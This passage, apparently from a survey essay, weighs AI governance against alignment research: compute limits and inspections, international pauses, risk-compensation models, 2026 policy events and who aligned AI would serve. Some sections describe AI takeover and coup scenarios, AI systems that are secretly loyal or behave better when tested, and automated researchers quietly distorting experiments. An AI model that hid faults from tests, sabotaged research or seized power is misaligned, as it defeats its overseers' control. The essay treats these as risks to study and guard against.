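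Whether inspectors could enforce the limit depends on how many chips a cheat would have to hide. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps half that over a long training run. At that speed, training would take about this long:

| Hidden chips | 10²² operations | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,600 | 3 hours | 2 weeks | 4 years |
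| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 3 weeks |

Somebody with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore pass the lower threshold within weeks but would need years to reach the upper one. A secret run of 10²⁶ operations within a year would take more than 6,000 chips and several megawatts. Scher and colleagues would use power and supply-chain records, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and challenge inspections to look for such a site. In the earlier example of two leaders deciding whether to race, cheating stopped being worthwhile once the chance of discovery passed about 64%. Inspectors might well have that chance of finding 6,000 chips within a year, but nobody has tested such inspections against a government determined to hide its chips.

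The ban on research looks harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues include it because better algorithms would weaken the limit on computation. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, then after four years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today, and the limit would have lost most of its effect without anybody breaking it. Scher and colleagues point to existing controls on nuclear and chemical weapons research. But an algorithm fits on a few pages and draws no power, so a government that discovered one in secret would leave inspectors much less to find than if it had built a data centre.

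How long a pause in AI development can last depends on who joins it. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. If superintelligence is five years away and alignment needs ten years of work, a six-month delay would help little and a two-year delay would still leave alignment three years short, so only an agreement that covers nearly everyone would be enough.

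A halt also helps only if researchers can use the time. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in much more capable systems, when it may be too late to recover from a failure. That is a good reason to stop before building such systems, but it also means researchers would spend the halt studying models that may not have the problems they most need to solve. They could still make progress on theory and on inspecting existing models, but a ten-year halt might advance alignment much less than ten years of ordinary research.

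Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the plan has other drawbacks. The world would go without the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and the powers needed for enforcement might help authoritarian governments. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand might reasonably reject the plan.

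### Binding every competitor

The second argument is that fines can remove the incentive to drop checks, even without a long halt. In the example of two companies whose directors stopped checking their software, each company gained 2 a year by dropping the checks if its rival kept them, and 3 if its rival dropped them too. If offenders were certain to be caught, a fine of more than 3 would make both companies keep their checks, and both would be better off than if neither had. If regulators catch only one offender in five, the fine has to exceed 15, which is as much as a company earns in its best year.

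More honest software can't replace the fine, because the directors had already heard an honest warning. If a law requires the checks, the companies also don't need to trust one another or make a private agreement, which competition law may forbid.

In July 2026 many people inside the industry asked for help of this kind in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Nolan (2026) describes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them.

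The letter did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one later. The letter is therefore weaker evidence of willingness to stop than readers might assume from the number of names. It does show that people from fiercely competing companies would welcome a rule that applied to all of them, as we would expect from the example of the two boards.

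However, a national law binds only companies in its jurisdiction. American developers that had to keep their checks could still fall behind Chinese developers that didn't, which is why both the letter and MIRI's plan extend beyond the United States.

### Whom aligned systems serve

Even if every developer solved alignment, somebody would still have to decide whose instructions the systems follow. Kosoy described three possible outcomes in 2020. If methods for aligning one system with one user fall behind AI's capabilities, AI serves nobody, and the future contains almost nothing that people value. If those methods keep up but methods for aligning AI as a whole with society don't, AI serves a small minority, which takes absolute power, or rival factions go to war. If both keep up, AI serves society. She ranked these from worst to best, though she could imagine a minority so bad that an AI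 serving nobody would be better.

Kosoy thought the remedy would depend on what powerful AI costs. If enormous investment produces a single dominant system, that system must be democratic by design, or there must be very secure control over who can use it. If AI is so cheap that ordinary people's systems are together as powerful as those of companies and governments, she still expected the market to favour a minority, because people with capital could use their money to gain more power through AI. She argued that only regulation could then spread the power more widely, and compared this to the state's monopoly on violence. Between these extremes, there would be several powerful systems but far fewer than there are people, and those systems would mainly need to be good at coordinating.

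She suggested that the most natural route to the best outcome was an AI that collected everyone's wishes and combined them fairly. Christiano thought this route unlikely. He doubted that such a procedure would or should replace the state, even if the state controlled AI that was aligned with it.

John Nay, who works on AI and law, argued in 2022 that intent alignment should not be the goal at all. He predicted that the people who get obedient AI first will suddenly have much more power than everyone else. They will then have a reason to obstruct any technique that would make AI answer to society, because it would take that power away. He therefore wanted researchers to begin with systems that learn society's values from democratic processes and authoritative ways of settling disputes, all run by humans.

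Researchers probably can't skip one-to-one alignment, as Nay wants them to. A developer who can't get an AI to do what one person wants will probably not get it to do what a legislature wants. One reader of Critch's post argued similarly that an agent helping two people draw up a contract within a policy written by a third needs one-to-one alignment to work well, because it has to understand and serve each of them. Nay's worry about the order of events still stands, but it is more a reason to settle who may control obedient systems before they exist than a reason to stop working on obedience. His proposal also needs a society whose values the AI will learn, and a system that had learned its values from American law would do little to reassure China.

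Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, reaches a similar worry from the opposite starting point. Seth Herd works on alignment and thinks researchers can probably solve it, at least to the point where AI follows orders. His argument has four steps:

1. The first artificial general intelligences will probably take orders. That is easier than giving them good values, and the people in charge of such projects like power.
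2. Their owners won't use them to stop everyone else from building more. An attempt would be difficult and might set off a nuclear war.
3. So more and more people acquire systems that can improve themselves.
4. Eventually one owner tells a system to hide, improve itself and take over. It might build self-replicating factories underground or away from Earth. Whoever attacks first probably wins, so the others have a reason not to wait.

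In the discussion, one reader argued that the second and fourth steps contradict each other. If the first attacker can defeat everyone, then attacking stops all rivals, so stopping them can't be so hard. Herd replied that an attack can succeed and still be very difficult. He feared that careful owners would delay until an attack would be bloodier, and that the worst owner might be the one to attack. Another reader doubted that attackers have such an advantage outside biotechnology. If defenders can usually survive a first strike, Herd's fourth step is much weaker.

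In Herd's argument, the risk of an attack rises with the number of owners. Suppose each owner has a one in 1,000 chance each year of ordering an attack. With five owners, the chance of at least one attack in 50 years is 22%. With 100 owners, it is 99%. Better one-to-one alignment doesn't reduce either figure, because the attacking system would be doing what its owner asked. Laws and treaties could reduce the number of owners or make each less likely to attack. The calculation ignores deterrence, and one reader argued that a larger number of owners could combine against an aggressor. Herd noted that the world has survived a nuclear standoff so far, but with only nine nuclear powers.

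After the discussion, Herd concluded that people might survive for a while if a few governments controlled a handful of AI systems. He hopes that the first leaders to talk to a superhuman AI will find the danger obvious, declare a worldwide moratorium and share the benefits to win over other governments. They would then use their own AI to enforce the moratorium. This depends heavily on leaders behaving well when they have the most to gain from doing otherwise. In the original post, Herd had written that he wasn't sure he wanted to keep helping with alignment until he had a clearer idea of where it would lead.

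An owner might also attack his own country's government. Successful coups have always needed people to carry them out, and soldiers and officials can refuse. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for Forethought, describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him alone. The head of an AI project could build systems that are secretly loyal to him, such as military robots that pass every security test and later obey his orders. Or a few senior people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to help with weapons, strategy, persuasion and hacking until they were strong enough to take over.

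A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* observed that if an AI seized a country and handed it to whoever gave the order, alignment would seem to be working. The reader also thought plotters would make it easy for a misaligned AI to keep the power, since they would have to trust it and couldn't easily use other people to control it. Alignment research would reduce that danger, but it would also make the plotters more likely to get what they wanted.

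Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several outside parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely and buy critical systems from more than one independent supplier. Most of these measures are governance, but checking for secret loyalties also needs technical research, because ordinary security tests won't catch a secretly loyal robot built to pass them.

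### Rules that need research, and rules that don't

Critch's scores for research areas reflect the idea that technical work can help governance by showing that demands on AI can be met. A governance demand, in his terms, is public or political pressure for AI to have or avoid some effect on society, such as "AI should be fair" or "AI should not lead to human extinction". A company that meets such a demand provides evidence that others can too. Researchers can provide evidence before any company has to meet the demand, by anticipating it and publishing the beginnings of a solution. Critch calls this legitimising the demand. It helps governance because legislators seldom pass a rule that looks impossible to follow.

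Suppose a legislature wants AI systems to explain their decisions on loans. Banks can say that nobody could comply if the methods for doing so are ten years away, but that excuse is much weaker if they are one year away. Critch insists that researchers should not exaggerate what their methods can do, because people would then stop believing such claims. He saw fairness and interpretability research as answering demands that already existed in 2020, and computational social choice as preparing for a future one.

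Shah pointed out that this idea also supports work that Critch gave his lowest scores. Most governance demands describe the required property in vague, everyday words. To meet one, developers have to work out which behaviour counts, train the system to behave that way and make sure it still does so in new situations. The last two steps draw on preference learning and robustness research. Shah expected that within a decade these methods would let developers ensure that language systems almost never deceive people into thinking they are human. If he is right, rules and alignment research depend equally on each other, because developers need the research to comply with a rule against deception, and rules are needed to get the results used.

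Another reader, who had worked for a medical equipment company, thought that governments could oversee AI companies without new research. A company that wants to sell a diagnostic device containing AI has to document its development and quality checks. The regulator can audit the records and keep the device off the market if the process wasn't good enough. Governments could require the same of companies that build other powerful AI. The reader ranked research on interpretability, fairness and accountability lower than Critch did because politicians who want oversight don't have to wait for that research.

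The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives this argument some support. According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. An auditor wouldn't have needed new science to ask who was watching the traffic leaving OpenAI's test environment, or to read the records.

But the value of test records depends on whether the tests would find the fault. The maker of a heart monitor can compare its readings with patients' actual heartbeats, and the monitor works the same whether or not an inspector is in the room. An AI system might recognise a test and behave better during it, so an auditor could confirm that a company had carried out every required test for deception and still not know whether the model was deceptive. The counterexample therefore works for security, record-keeping, incident reports and control over who uses a system,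 but not for rules about what a system is trying to do, where the most dangerous alignment failures occur.

Critch also doubted that existing law could manage an economy full of powerful, individually aligned AI. Christiano replied that existing institutions would have AI too, and could use it to negotiate and draft agreements. This is a fair reply about the long run, but regulators have to write the first rules before they have such help. They may also have to get that help from the companies they regulate, and would then need some way to check a company's model when using it for advice about that company.

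### Rules that miss their target

More governance is not always better. One critic of Critch's post said he seemed to assume that accountability was good by default. Established companies can capture a regulator and get rules that are lenient for them and strict for new competitors. Voters may demand rules about activities they don't understand. The critic doubted that the details of European data-protection law, which Critch had praised, served Europeans' interests very closely. Critch answered that the law was valuable mainly because it started the process of governments deciding what technology companies may do with data about people. He agreed that researchers should support only demands that deserve it.

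Rules can also apply to the wrong stage of development. By September 2026 the White House had a voluntary scheme that lets the government get up to 30 days' early access to new models, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*. But one of the two OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. A review just before release would have missed it, because the damage happened during internal testing. A rule on how companies contain their models during testing would have been more useful, and the medical-device approach could supply one.

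Herd's argument and the risk of coups suggest that a governance rule could also fail by concentrating powerful AI in a few well-supervised projects. This would reduce the number of owners who might attack, but it would bring the remaining owners closer to the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. They propose sharing systems with several outside parties, which helps only if those parties can restrain the project without each commanding a superhuman system of its own.

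### What governments did in 2026

The American government acted most forcefully with powers it already had. Axios reported that in June the Commerce Department made Anthropic take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline. According to Nolan, Anthropic suspended the models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found similar capabilities. So a government can interrupt a leading AI company's business without a new law. But Nolan says the government made these decisions with few rules and little transparency, which makes it hard for a company to know in advance what it has to do.

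At the end of September, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

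By 3 December, when US officials met the companies that had signed the accord, some of its commitments had deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They also promised to announce a process for monitoring whether models gain access to other systems in unexpected ways, which is directly relevant to what happened in July. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day. These measures are sensible, but a company that misses a deadline breaks no law, and each company hires its own auditor.

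Some rules are binding. California's SB 53 is in force, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have also passed laws, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

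In the example of the two boards, these fines would be too small. Even if a company's turnover were four times the 15 it earned by being the only one to drop its checks, a 3% fine would be only 1.8, less than the 2 it gained. The Commission's power to have a model withdrawn from the European market is a greater threat, since losing its European customers could easily cost a company more than the checks. The United States still had no mandatory national framework in September, although Axios listed several bills before Congress, including one to ban superintelligence permanently.

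Diplomacy produced less, though in September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' statements, which appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ little except that the US statement uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing models before release and in keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

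Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claimed they had agreed on minimum guardrails, but it is a minor outlet and gave no terms. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported a pledge to cooperate more on AI but no major breakthrough. Days before the summit, Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology, and Beijing was threatening countermeasures.

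A quick, believable message through an incident channel might still keep a malfunction like the one in Critch's Flash War from starting a real war. But the channel doesn't limit what either country builds, and it works only if the government whose system has failed is willing to admit it.

These events suggest that officials can act within weeks when they use existing powers, as can companies when they agree to cooperate. The accord came about two months after "Pacing the Frontier". New binding law takes much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until 2026. By December 2026 no government had bound itself to limit the training of more powerful AI, the central term of MIRI's plan.

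### Verification or political will

Scher and colleagues believe that their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that the political will is missing. "Pacing the Frontier" puts more weight on the lack of tools. Which obstacle matters more depends on how much the rule requires.

The obstacle to modest rules is mostly political. Governments already require records, outside audits and incident reports for medical devices, so if American law doesn't require them of every AI developer, the reason isn't a lack of ways to check compliance. The United States and China also didn't need verification to hold a dialogue, yet by late November they had announced little beyond talks and a communication channel.

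A halt would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count chips, but they would at first need physical access to data centres, where they might learn commercial and military secrets. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant devices on the chips themselves, which would reduce inspections and let owners use more chips for safe purposes. Nobody has a comparable method for detecting secret research on algorithms. Delay also makes verification harder, because more countries may learn to make advanced chips and building a dangerous model may take fewer of them.

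Research on verification can make governments more willing to accept an agreement as well as better able to enforce it. A president who would refuse to let Chinese inspectors into an American data centre might accept a device that reports only whether a chip is training a model. Such research is much less likely to persuade a government that sees AI mainly as a way to get ahead of its rival.

A small trial would help distinguish the technical obstacles to a halt from the political ones. Each government could let the other's inspectors count the chips in one civilian data centre and check records of how they were used. Existing methods are good enough for this, and neither side would have to pause any training. If the inspectors were easy to fool, researchers would know what to improve. If the governments refused even this trial, better verification technology would probably not be enough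 to make them sign a halt.

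## What one more researcher adds in each field

The field that addresses the largest danger may not be the one where another researcher helps most. Suppose fires kill more people in a town than floods do, but the town has 200 firefighters and one flood engineer. A second flood engineer may well save more lives than a 201st firefighter. Critch and Christiano disagreed about how dangerous each kind of AI failure is, and also about how much alignment research makes anyone safer and how much of it companies would have paid for anyway.

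### Whether better methods make deployed systems safer

Suppose a company releases its system once it scores 90 for reliability, and the score rises by 10 points a year. If a researcher finds a method that adds 5 points, the company releases the system six months sooner, but the system is no more reliable than it would otherwise have been. Pass-through, the share of the improvement that reaches the deployed system, is therefore zero. Governments also have six months less to negotiate a treaty.

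Critch thinks this is roughly what happens with robustness research. He grants that companies also care about other qualities, but says reliability outweighs them so heavily in real release decisions that he can treat it as the only one.

Christiano suggested that a company might instead release its system when reliability and speed add up to a certain total. If each rises by 10 points a year, the total rises by 20, so the same 5-point method brings the release forward by only three months. Ordinary progress would have added 2.5 points of reliability in those three months. The released system is therefore 2.5 points slower than it would have been and 2.5 points more reliable, which is half of the method's 5-point improvement.

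The two models are versions of one formula. If reliability rises by *r* points a year and speed by *v*, and the company counts a point of speed as worth *w* points of reliability, pass-through is

*wv* / (*r* + *wv*).

When both qualities improve at the same rate and count equally, this is 50%. If a point of speed is worth a tenth of a point of reliability, the figure is 9%, which is close to Critch's view. If speed counts as much as reliability and improves three times as fast, it rises to 75%. So the disagreement is about how companies decide when to release a product. Researchers could study this by comparing past releases with the test results the companies had at the time.

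Two decisions from 2026 look more like Critch's model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it failed a standard, and Anthropic said it would extend its training delay if its progress on security and alignment was unsatisfactory. In both cases, better alignment methods would probably have let the company go ahead sooner.

But Critch's model also keeps the standard fixed at 90, and better methods can raise it. One reader of his post argued that good alignment techniques would strengthen the demand that companies not sell products that do things nobody wants. This argument applies Critch's own account of how research helps governance to a field he rated 1 out of 10. If regulators raise the standard to 95 because a new method makes 95 achievable, the public gets the whole improvement.

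Other researchers try to reduce the alignment tax. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats developers as reasonable but rushed people who weigh safety against usefulness. In this model, better capabilities can also lead to more caution, because a developer whose system is already very useful may not mind losing some of that usefulness. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends measuring the trade-off on realistic tasks and improving the performance of safe designs. For example, an agent that explains its reasoning readably may be slower than one that doesn't, so researchers can work on making it faster. However, Redwood Research cautions that lost usefulness may be less than half of what determines whether a precaution is politically feasible.

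### When developers use a safety gain to take more risk

People may drive faster in safer cars. Economists call this risk compensation, and *Notes on risk compensation* applies it to AI. Its example is training on human ratings, the best-known use of preference learning. Such training makes models more reliable, so companies may feel comfortable releasing more capable and more dangerous ones.

The post's main model has a single AI company, so the effect doesn't depend on competition. Outsiders do an amount *S* of safety work, and the company then chooses a level of capability *C*. Everyone survives with probability e^(−*C*/*S*). The company values survival at *C* + *b*, where *b* is how much better it considers a world without AI than a catastrophe. One more unit of capability raises the value of survival by a proportion 1/(*C* + *b*) and lowers its probability by a proportion 1/*S*. The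 company stops where the two are equal, which means

*C* = *S* − *b*.

The table shows the results when *b* is 1. The last column adds the limit that the company can't build anything with a capability above 1.

| Safety work | Capability chosen | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if capability can't exceed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 88% |

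In the third column, more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. If *b* is 0, survival stays at 37% however much work outsiders do. In the last column, more safety work makes a catastrophe less likely, because the company already builds the most capable system it can and so can't use the extra safety to take more risk. The precise results depend on the formula for survival, which the writer chose for simplicity.

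A reader objected that the last column describes the real world better, because AI companies were holding back very little and might never hold back much. He added that a lot of technical safety work, such as testing models, helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes an unusually optimistic developer less likely to press ahead. The writer agreed that companies had shown little restraint so far but expected more once systems offered both great benefits and great dangers. The pauses of 2026 suggest that this has begun. If so, risk compensation deserves more attention now than when companies released nearly everything they could build.

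Competition gives developers another reason to trade a safety gain for more performance. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of this, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains it through a puzzle. In the puzzle, researchers find a cheap way to align most AI systems and every company learns how to use it, but a few years later the deployed systems are as risky as before. In the model, each company can get more performance by accepting more risk. The discovery makes any given level of performance safer, so companies push for higher performance to beat their rivals, which can cancel the whole safety benefit.

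A safety discovery doesn't lead companies to speed up if they are already near the limit of the performance they can achieve. Reckless companies tend to be near that limit, so a safety discovery helps most when developers care least about safety. More careful companies have room to speed up, so only a large safety improvement is sure to reduce the risk. Modeling Cooperation notes that the model leaves out the possibility that safer methods might encourage researchers to raise the performance limit itself. In the model, a safety discovery can also make the total risk higher than before, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions.

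The effect also depends on how quickly safety becomes harder as systems improve. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a system's safety as the output of the company's safety research divided by the system's performance raised to a power *θ*. Suppose a discovery doubles that output and the company responds by doubling performance. If *θ* is 1, the system is as safe as before. If *θ* is 0.5, its safety on the model's scale is about 40% higher.

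### A race in which safer technology is more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states racing to use a powerful technology. Each state's knowledge has three levels, and each period the state has a 25% chance of moving up one. At the top level, the technology is perfectly safe. Below that level, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker and safer version if it has one, or wait. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by 0.3, the measure of enmity in the draft's first example.

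Suppose one state is at the second level and the other at the first. How they behave depends on how likely the most powerful version is to cause a disaster each time a state uses it:

- Below about 17%, both use it.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the weaker state waits, and the leader uses a safer version unless its rival catches up.
- Above about 20%, both wait. If the weaker state catches up, they use only the safer version.

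With the draft's numbers, the model gives about a 4% chance that the race ends in disaster when each use of the most powerful version carries a 22% risk, because nobody uses that version. If engineers reduce the risk per use to 18%, the overall chance of disaster rises to about 9%. At 16% it is about 17%, because both states now use the technology immediately. Even if engineers get the risk per use down to 5%, the overall chance is still about 5%, slightly higher than when the risk per use was 22%.

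Stafford and colleagues find that safety research starts to reduce the risk of disaster earlier when enmity is high. Bitter rivals are already willing to use a dangerous technology, so making it safer does less to encourage them to use it. The same pattern holds for reckless companies. Enmity is still undesirable, because in the model it never lowers the risk of disaster and often raises it.

The example has only three levels of knowledge and focuses on the safest equilibrium when there are several, so its 17% threshold isn't a property of AI. It also assumes that both states know the risk. A state that mistook a 22% risk for 10% might use the technology anyway, and then reducing the true risk would help. Overconfident advisors like those in Clifton's story would make such mistakes likely.

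*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) lends some support to another of the draft's predictions, that a state which is behind but still able to win may cut corners. Participants played a race in which they could develop a technology safely or unsafely. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. They didn't risk anything like a real disaster, but their choices suggest that attitudes to risk are only part of why people cut corners.

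Cooperative AI and governance can reduce the reward for cutting corners on safety. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. A credible promise to share the benefits of winning would give a state that is slightly behind less reason to gamble. It would also make better alignment methods less likely to encourage a gamble.

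### How much of the gain survives

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a more recent model that gives a figure for pass-through. In it, three companies compete while sharing the risk of catastrophe, and each divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. At first they put 50% into capability and 5% into safety. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as the top of a range.

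If all three companies had to put 25% into safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 53.6%. If they all followed a common limit on capability research, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%. One company slowing down alone would achieve much less than the common limit, because its rivals would slow only part of the way.

Under Gan's formulas, the larger safety budget would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 46% if the companies kept their original pace. If they instead put all their remaining computing power into capability and finish in about 16 months, the chance is 53.6%. About three quarters of the reduction therefore remains, which is much closer to Christiano's expectation than to Critch's.

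The model still favours coordination heavily, partly because of the assumption that five times as much computing power makes companies learn about safety only 1.6 times as fast. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. A researcher with a new idea might also make everyone's safety budget more productive, which is different from spending more on existing methods.

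The comparison also doesn't show which field one more researcher should join. Gan compares two large changes, multiplying three companies' safety budgets by five and getting those companies to accept a common limit. No single researcher can bring about either, and it may be easier to contribute a little to one than to the other.

In these models, alignment research has a good chance of lowering risk when developers are already moving as fast as they can, when a discovery is large, or when a rule stops them from using the gain to go faster. It helps least when developers are held back mainly by fear of an accident and competitors will respond to a small improvement by taking more risk. Governance therefore makes alignment research more useful, in addition to any direct effect it has on risk.

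### Who would do the work anyway

Critch argues that companies will fund alignment because they can't sell systems that ignore what customers want. In 2020 he scored his ten research areas for neglect, with an estimate for the past and a forecast for the future. A higher neglect score means the area gets less attention than it should. He also scored each area for educational value, meaning how much a researcher learns about existential safety by working on it. All scores are out of 10.

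| Research area | Neglect in 2015 | In 2020 | Forecast for 2030 | Educational value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Agent foundations | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Fairness | 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
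| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The forecast of 0 for multi-agent reinforcement learning counts against citing Critch as evidence that cooperation between AI systems will stay neglected. He expected this area to grow because agents that play against one another provide useful training material. He instead expected the market to neglect work that gives society control over AI, especially accountability.

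Critch also expected interpretability to become much less neglected, because companies would need it to develop their own products. If you multiply helpfulness by neglect, a cruder calculation than any Critch made, interpretability ranks second in 2020, behind accountability, and joint fifth by 2030. Students following his advice therefore had a stronger reason to choose interpretability in 2020 than they do now.

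Critch's measure of neglect depends on how many people he thinks should work in a field, as well as how many do. He scored human-robot interaction as somewhat neglected, although it was an established field, because he would like to see nearly everyone in AI move into it. He thought this would make researchers think more often about real people.

Staffing has changed a lot since the dispute began. Critch complained in 2021 that almost everyone worried about extinction from AI was working on alignment and almost nobody on cooperation. Stephen McAleese, who has surveyed the organisations in the field, estimated that in 2022 about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 100 on non-technical work such as governance. By 2025, he estimated, the technical field had doubled to 600 and the non-technical field had grown fivefold to 500, so a new governance researcher was no longer joining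 a tiny field.

The size of the cooperative AI field is harder to measure, because much of the relevant work is done under other names. The Cooperative AI Foundation began in 2021 with a commitment of $15 million. In 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment alone. AI companies probably spend much more than either amount on alignment, but they don't publish comparable figures.

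Companies have both cut and increased their spending on safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future superhuman AI. In late 2026, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security. The 2025 paper also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts said society should give safety research a higher priority, up from 68% a year earlier. The survey is weak evidence about alignment in particular, because its definition of safety research covered other subjects too.

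Critch said he would send the next researcher to alignment if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want. They are plainly still trying, so by that test he has no reason to change his mind. But the disagreement is about whether their effort is enough, which the test doesn't measure, and OpenAI's effort was not enough for GPT-6.1 Astra.

One reader of Critch's original post feared that companies would stop at "slipshod" alignment. A product might pass internal review and cause no immediate lawsuits, but still act disastrously in an unfamiliar situation. Companies have much more reason to fix faults that customers notice than to look for a fault that appears only when a system has the chance to seize power. If this is right, preference learning for ordinary products gets plenty of money, while work on detecting and preventing rare, hidden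 failures is neglected. A new alignment researcher could therefore end up in either a crowded or a neglected subject.

### The view that alignment will come by default

Some researchers think ordinary progress on current alignment methods will be enough. A sceptic asked them whether a company could use those methods and their likely successors to build an AI that would stop everybody else from building artificial general intelligence until 2125, change human life as little as possible in the meantime, and then shut itself down. The sceptic thought humanity was nowhere near able to do this, and that any superintelligent system built soon would do many other things and ignore the instruction to shut down.

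One defender of the optimistic view put the chance that alignment would fail in this case at about 5%, although he doubted that any company could gain that much power over its rivals. Another put the chance of success below 50% but thought the real task was easier. In his view, people need only an AI they can trust not to sabotage the next stage of AI research, then a successor they can trust in the same way, and so on until the systems are strong enough to disempower humanity.

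These answers can support either side of the dispute. A 5% chance of losing control of a system that powerful would be an excellent reason for one more person to work on alignment. But people who put the chance that low tend to worry more about what other people will do. The first defender considered rule by a small group fairly likely and thought gradual disempowerment was a problem. A third participant worried mainly that people would make bad decisions. If they are right about alignment, the next researcher would do more good in governance.

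### When AI does the research

AI systems are beginning to do some alignment research, and Anthropic was developing automated alignment researchers by August 2026. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites Amodei's view that current models have greatly raised the productivity of safety research. This could make another human researcher more or less valuable.

Suppose a researcher spends 80% of their time writing code and running experiments, and AI can do all of this instantly. The other 20% goes on choosing problems and checking whether the results mean anything. The researcher can then do at most five times as much, because that 20% still takes just as long. Researchers who are good at choosing problems and checking results become very valuable, and those who mainly run experiments become easier to replace.

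Checking is unusually important here, because the AI systems doing the research may have the faults it is meant to find. A system acting to protect its own goals could run 99 honest experiments and distort one. Humans, or separate systems that don't share the fault, need to be able to catch the distorted one.

Automation probably has less effect on governance than on one-to-one alignment. A model can draft a treaty in minutes, but it can't give two governments a reason to trust each other. As AI takes over more technical work, people who can negotiate or run inspections may become more useful relative to people who can program. Cooperative AI falls somewhere between the two fields, because AI can run thousands of simulated negotiations but rival principals still have to accept the results.

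Starting alignment research early also has an advantage. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), safety knowledge reduces every later danger, so knowledge gained early protects more of what follows. On the other hand, better models will be able to do the research more cheaply, which is a reason to wait. A method for catching sabotage by automated researchers is a good candidate for early work because every result those researchers produce afterwards depends on it.

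### How large each danger is

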